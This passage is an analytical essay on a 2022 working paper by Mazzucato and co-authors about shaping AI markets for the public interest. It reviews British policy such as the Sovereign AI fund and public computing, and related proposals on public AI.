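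Clifford emphasises speed, and the cost of any conditions that slow adoption depends on how much AI adds to growth, which economists dispute. Mazzucato and Valletti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that it will raise productivity by at most 0.07% a year over a decade, and Philippe Aghion's estimate of 1.3% a year. In an economy of £3 trillion, about the size of Britain's, losing one year of those gains would cost roughly £2 billion on the first estimate and £39 billion on the second. A government that believes Aghion should be far more reluctant to delay a useful system to get better terms. It could still demand openness or a share of the profits, which need not take long to negotiate if it has standard contracts ready.

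ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, argues in *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI* that competition policy gets sidelined when people see it as a threat to inward investment. Public services default to established technology companies, and British firms lack the large customers they need to grow.

### Public computing and its suppliers

The government has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold. Researchers and start-ups can use these machines without renting from Amazon or Microsoft, and officials can decide which projects get priority. But the government still has to buy the chips, and much of the money may go to Nvidia. Extra public demand may also raise chip prices when supply is limited.

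This risk is clearest with vouchers for commercial cloud services. Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts in several countries, some of whom described schemes in which governments needlessly subsidised purchases by large domestic companies from large foreign ones. With public ownership, the state at least keeps the computer it paid for. To reduce dependence on one supplier, Davies and Vipra recommend open software standards and reserving some capacity to test hardware from smaller firms. Clifford also wanted a range of hardware providers. The government has begun to fund alternatives too. In November, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced an investment in the chip designer Fractile. But Davies and Vipra consider it nearly impossible for most countries to bring chip production home in the short to medium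 term.

Private data centres will matter more than public ones. Clifford expected publicly controlled computing to be the smallest part of the country's supply, and according to DSIT, the government's five AI Growth Zones had generated £28.2 billion in investment by January 2026. These zones offer developers faster planning decisions and better access to electricity. Darling wants "hard public-interest conditions" on private access to public data, energy and land. The zones would be a sensible place to start, since data centres need both electricity and planning permission. A government could, for example, require each data centre in a zone to reserve some capacity for universities at cost.

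### The Sovereign AI Fund

In April 2026, the government launched Clifford's proposed investment unit as Sovereign AI, a £500 million venture fund. The fund explained in *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) that British companies had too often needed to raise money abroad. It offers start-ups between £1 million and £10 million, along with up to a million hours of processor time on public computers. The fund tells founders on its website that any serious venture capitalist can write a cheque, and that "we match their terms".

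Three months later, Darling published replies to freedom of information requests from his organisation, The New Contract. More than a third of the companies that the fund had backed were US-owned, and the government had attached no conditions to its investments. Darling's article doesn't define "US-owned", which might cover subsidiaries of American groups but also start-ups that British founders run through American holding companies, which would be much less troubling.

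The National Security and Investment Act 2021 allows ministers to block takeovers that threaten national security, so Darling goes too far in adding that the state is helpless to stop these companies from moving abroad or selling themselves to a technology giant. The act would not stop a sale that only cost Britain jobs and tax revenue, but a condition on public support could, for instance by making a company repay the support if it left within five years. Venture investors normally receive shares, so taxpayers may still profit from a sale. The fund's approach therefore fits Ramos and Mazzucato's wish to share rewards better than their wish to influence what companies do.

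Later measures had clearer purposes. In August 2026 the government opened a £100 million scheme to buy AI for specific problems, including NHS productivity and the security of AI agents. It offers upfront payments to firms that lack the cash reserves to compete for ordinary contracts. The companies will keep the intellectual property they create so that they can sell it elsewhere, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). That is generous, but it helps small firms grow, as Mazzucato and Valletti wanted. The government could ask for a cheap NHS licence in return and still leave ownership with the company.

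In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £60 million for the fund, to make the country less reliant on foreign technology. The same package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for their models. These are valuable tools, but the laboratory may find them hard to give up when the credits run out.

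The fund relies on expertise from the industry it invests in. Its managing partner spent a decade in venture capital before joining in 2026, and stands to profit from three start-ups that the fund has backed, according to leaked disclosures that Williamson (2026) reported in *Revealed* on 4 December. Two of these interests come from profit-sharing arrangements with former employers, and the third is a personal investment. The interests aren't evidence that anyone made an improper award, and the managing partner had declared them to the department. But the public learned of them only because officials attached the documents to an email by mistake. Davies and Vipra recommend clear conflict-of-interest rules and published funding criteria for public computing, and a public investment fund needs them just as much.

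## How the paper was received and where its ideas went

The working paper seems to have attracted little attention. Libraries catalogued it and Stanford listed it, but no review, rebuttal or government response is known. This is only weak evidence that the paper had little influence, because few working papers get any of these and officials can absorb an idea without citing its source. Several later works on AI policy contain similar ideas, but most either draw on Mazzucato's other writing or show no sign of her influence.

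### A citation in a history of British AI policy

Matt Davies cites the working paper in *A Lost Decade?* (2024), an essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research body. He uses it as an example of the case for shaping AI markets, and quotes its aim of bringing domestic investment into line with "economic, societal and national security objectives". Davies later co-wrote *Computing Commons*, the study of public computing.

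Neither the abstract nor the published opening mentions national security. Including it makes the authors' idea of the public interest broader and harder to apply. A government could cite national security to justify the facial recognition systems that Ramos and Mazzucato later gave as an example of a bad direction for AI.

In the same footnote, Davies credits two other writers with similar ideas. One of them, Harry Farmer of the Ada Lovelace Institute, published his report eight months before the working paper. Davies therefore treats the paper as part of a school of thought, without suggesting it founded one.

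His own argument is close to the paper's. He writes that British governments after 2010 measured success in AI by the number of start-ups and the amount of private investment, and assumed that a bigger industry would benefit the public. He objects that the idea of an AI race leads governments to think they can affect the pace of technological change but not its direction.

Davies also describes an earlier attempt to apply Mazzucato's ideas. Theresa May's government, which Mazzucato briefly advised, built its industrial strategy around four "grand challenges", one of which was to grow the AI and data economy. Davies thinks the government borrowed only her language, because each challenge roughly matched a sector of the economy. He is a little harsh, since in 2018 the government gave the AI challenge its own mission of using AI to diagnose and treat chronic diseases earlier by 2030, which is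 much like the hypothetical lung cancer programme. But by 2021 a new government had replaced the strategy with a "Plan for Growth".

The episode predates the working paper and points to a practical weakness in the paper's approach. Davies cites a count of 11 growth plans or industrial strategies between 2010 and 2023, under nine business secretaries and seven chancellors. A tax credit can survive that much turnover because it doesn't depend on continued commitment to a particular goal, whereas a twelve-year mission needs several governments to support the same goal.

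Davies concedes that Britain has less influence over the direction of AI than the United States, China or the European Union, and that this is unlikely to change soon. He would use Britain's assets, such as NHS data, to bargain for AI that protects privacy and helps with problems like drug discovery. This aim is more modest than the global agenda that Mazzucato and her co-authors proposed in 2022.

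### The IPPR's three-part plan

In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted an international AI safety summit, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank, called for a "mission-driven industrial strategy for AI". Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2023) wrote in *Artificial intelligence for public value creation* that policy can steer innovation, which is also the working paper's central claim.

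Their reference list, however, includes nothing by Mazzucato or IIPP. They cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson on how policy can steer technology, and Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik on industrial policy. Several sources had by then argued that governments can influence the direction of technology, so the resemblance does not show that they took the idea from the 2022 paper.

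The plan is still useful for comparison because it is more specific than the working paper's abstract. It has three parts:

1. **An industrial strategy with public goals.** Government would use subsidies, taxes and public infrastructure to encourage uses of AI that serve aims such as better health and jobs. Elected politicians would choose the aims, with help from methods such as citizens' assemblies.
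2. **Supervision.** A new Advanced AI Monitoring Hub would track where and how people use the most important AI systems, and share what it learned with existing regulators.
3. **Competition policy.** Regulators would act early to stop a few companies from dominating the market.

The monitoring hub addresses governments' limited knowledge of the direction AI is taking, which is a problem for anyone who wants to change it. AI companies hold detailed records of how customers use their products, but in 2023 they did not routinely share these records with regulators. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan wanted officials to be able to query the records through a secure connection, as British financial regulators had done in a pilot scheme. A government could then check whether a subsidy for medical AI had led more hospitals to use it. The hub would need strict privacy rules, because people tell chatbots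 about private matters such as their illnesses and marriages.

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan also define harm more broadly than the summit's organisers did. Besides misuse and accidents, they count "structural harms", which include rising inequality and the opportunity cost of failing to use AI for public benefit. On this definition, a safe and profitable AI industry could still do harm by neglecting valuable work. The plan includes no estimate of what that work would have cost.

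The IPPR kept to this position. In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, Jung (2026) describes the AI ecosystem as "fundamentally misaligned with the public interest". In the acknowledgements, Jung thanks Davies and Rainer Kattel, a professor at IIPP, for their advice. The IPPR was therefore in contact with Mazzucato's institute by 2026, although the acknowledgements don't show which ideas came from whom.

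### Public AI

Public AI means AI systems or components with public access, public purposes and some degree of public control. It gives public bodies a more direct influence on what gets built, because they help provide the technology themselves. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) made an early proposal in *An Alternative to Regulation*, describing an effort to develop AI models that governments or other public bodies would fund, provide and govern. They addressed the proposal to machine learning researchers and presented it as both an alternative and a complement to regulation.

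Public Knowledge's *Public AI* (2024), a policy paper by the Public AI Network, called for public investment at every layer of the technology, from computing power upwards. The most detailed account is *Public AI* (2025), a white paper by Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, with support from the think tank Open Future. It opens with Ramos and Mazzucato's December 2022 commentary, as does a shorter version on the OECD's AI policy site, also called *Public AI*.

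Sieker and colleagues credit Mazzucato and IIPP, but mainly for works other than the 2022 working paper. They take part of their definition of "public" from a 2024 IIPP report on digital infrastructure and cite Mazzucato's articles on market creation and the common good. The newspaper commentary may have reached more people than the working paper.

#### Three tests of publicness

The white paper has three tests for whether AI infrastructure is public:

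- **Public attributes:** can people get access to it, inspect it and connect it to other systems?
- **Public functions:** does it help to achieve public goals, such as wider access to knowledge?
- **Public control:** does the public oversee it, fund it or produce it?

A system can have public attributes but hardly any public function, as with a tool for finding lung cancer that anyone can download but no hospital uses. A secret commercial tool that finds thousands of early cancers for the NHS would have the opposite combination. Sieker and colleagues make a similar point about models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. These companies publish the numerical settings that a model acquires in training, so that others can adapt it, but reveal too little about the training data for outsiders to check it properly.

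The public functions test is the closest of the three to the working paper's concern with direction. The other two are about who can use a technology and who governs it, and a publicly owned model could pass both while doing only what commercial models already do.

#### The six-level scale

Few if any AI systems completely pass all three tests, so Sieker and colleagues place them on a scale from mostly commercial to fully public.

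| Level | What it covers | Example | Public control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commercial components that anyone can use | PyTorch, software for building AI models, originally from Meta | Low to moderate |
| 2 | Commercial platforms with a public purpose | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data | Low |
| 3 | Public computing | The EU's AI Factories | Moderate to high |
| 4 | Publicly provided components | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of voice recordings | High |
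| 5 | Complete open systems that depend on commercial computing | OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI | Low, at least over computing |
| 6 | Complete public systems | Alia, a language model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Moderate to high |

The scale's order is not entirely consistent. Sieker and colleagues say digital infrastructure must at least be under public control to count as public, yet control drops from high at level 4 to low at level 5. OLMo seems to rank above Common Voice because it is a complete system, even though its makers trained it on Google's computers. A government using the scale to decide what to fund might therefore choose a model it could not run without Google instead of a dataset it could keep.

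Level 6 systems can also depend on commercial suppliers. The supercomputer behind Alia, MareNostrum 5, uses Nvidia chips, although Sieker and colleagues describe Level 6 systems as free from commercial dependencies. The scale is more helpful for identifying what a particular project lacks. For instance, a public computing centre could become more public by giving priority to researchers who publish their models.

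#### A retreat from reshaping the market

In the white paper, Sieker and colleagues endorse market shaping in principle but doubt that governments can do much of it. They quote a report by Davies and two co-authors, who wanted to use public computing for "fundamentally reshaping the dynamics of AI development", and reply that this may be "too ambitious or unrealistic" when a few companies have so much power. They would rather reduce dependence on those companies and build alternatives. The shorter version on the OECD site includes the quotation but omits their doubts about it.

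This is a significant change from the working paper, in which Mazzucato and her co-authors sought to influence AI development as a whole. A government could build an excellent public model while the large companies carried on as before, though the model might still affect them indirectly. In another proposal reviewed in the white paper, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in the United States predicts that contractors will lower their prices if government can do the work itself.

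Small models are the most convincing examples of a public alternative, because they have a clear purpose and do not require a government to outspend Google. Singapore's SEA-LION project builds models for Southeast Asian languages, including Khmer and Lao, that the large companies have served poorly. Alia covers Spanish and four other official languages of Spain.

Sieker and colleagues also want at least one fully open model with abilities close to those of the best commercial systems. This is much harder to reconcile with their advice to stay out of the AI race, because the model would have to keep up with the companies in that race. They note that xAI built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and doubled it by the end of the year, at a likely cost of several billion dollars. Their recommendations explicitly leave out the economics of deployment, which they say depend on local conditions,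 but a government needs a cost estimate to decide whether such a model is worth having.

Supporters of public AI also disagree about the role of the state. In a proposal that Sieker and colleagues discuss, the Mozilla Foundation calls for an ecosystem in which neither large technology companies nor national governments can decide the future of AI alone. Mazzucato would probably accept that governments should not decide alone, since she wants them to work with companies and civil society. But she wants the state to lead in setting a direction, while Mozilla is wary of depending too much on the state.

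### The authors after 2022

Mazzucato has kept to the paper's central claim. In *Governments Must Shape AI Future*, Mazzucato and Gernone (2024) responded to the European Union's AI Act, a broad set of rules for AI systems. They argued that regulation was necessary but insufficient, and that governments should also take an active part in designing AI systems.

Mazzucato has since described the obstacles in more confrontational terms. The 2022 abstract describes market shaping as a way to align public bodies and private firms. Two years later, Mazzucato and Gernone described the rise of a dominant technology as the result of a power struggle between companies, governments and universities, and warned that the incentives in AI favour rent extraction. If they are right, a shared goal will not be enough to get companies to cooperate, and governments will need the bargaining power to attach conditions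 to public money.

In February 2025, Mazzucato applied the argument to Europe in an essay for the Paris AI summit, published by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *Resisting digital feudalism*. She wrote that the issue was whether Europeans could pioneer an approach centred on public value, not whether they could win an arms race with China and the United States. The 2022 paper had called for a global agenda. A European approach would be easier to start because it doesn't require the United States and China to agree, but it would leave the largest AI companies outside Europe's direct control.

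Mazzucato has moved from writing about the public interest to writing about the common good, including in the title of her 2026 book, *The Common Good Economy*. According to Sieker and colleagues, her idea of the common good includes both a goal and how people pursue it, so participation, shared learning and accountability matter in their own right. This partly answers the complaint that the working paper's abstract leaves the public interest undefined, because it describes how a government should choose its aims for AI. It still doesn't explain what a government should do when two of those aims conflict.

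Mazzucato wrote these later works without Schaake, Krier or Entsminger, so they are not evidence of what those three now think. Schaake's own book, *The Tech Coup* (2024), is about the power that technology companies have taken from democratic governments. She shares Mazzucato's worry about that power, but she starts from democracy and the rule of law, while Mazzucato starts from the economics of innovation.
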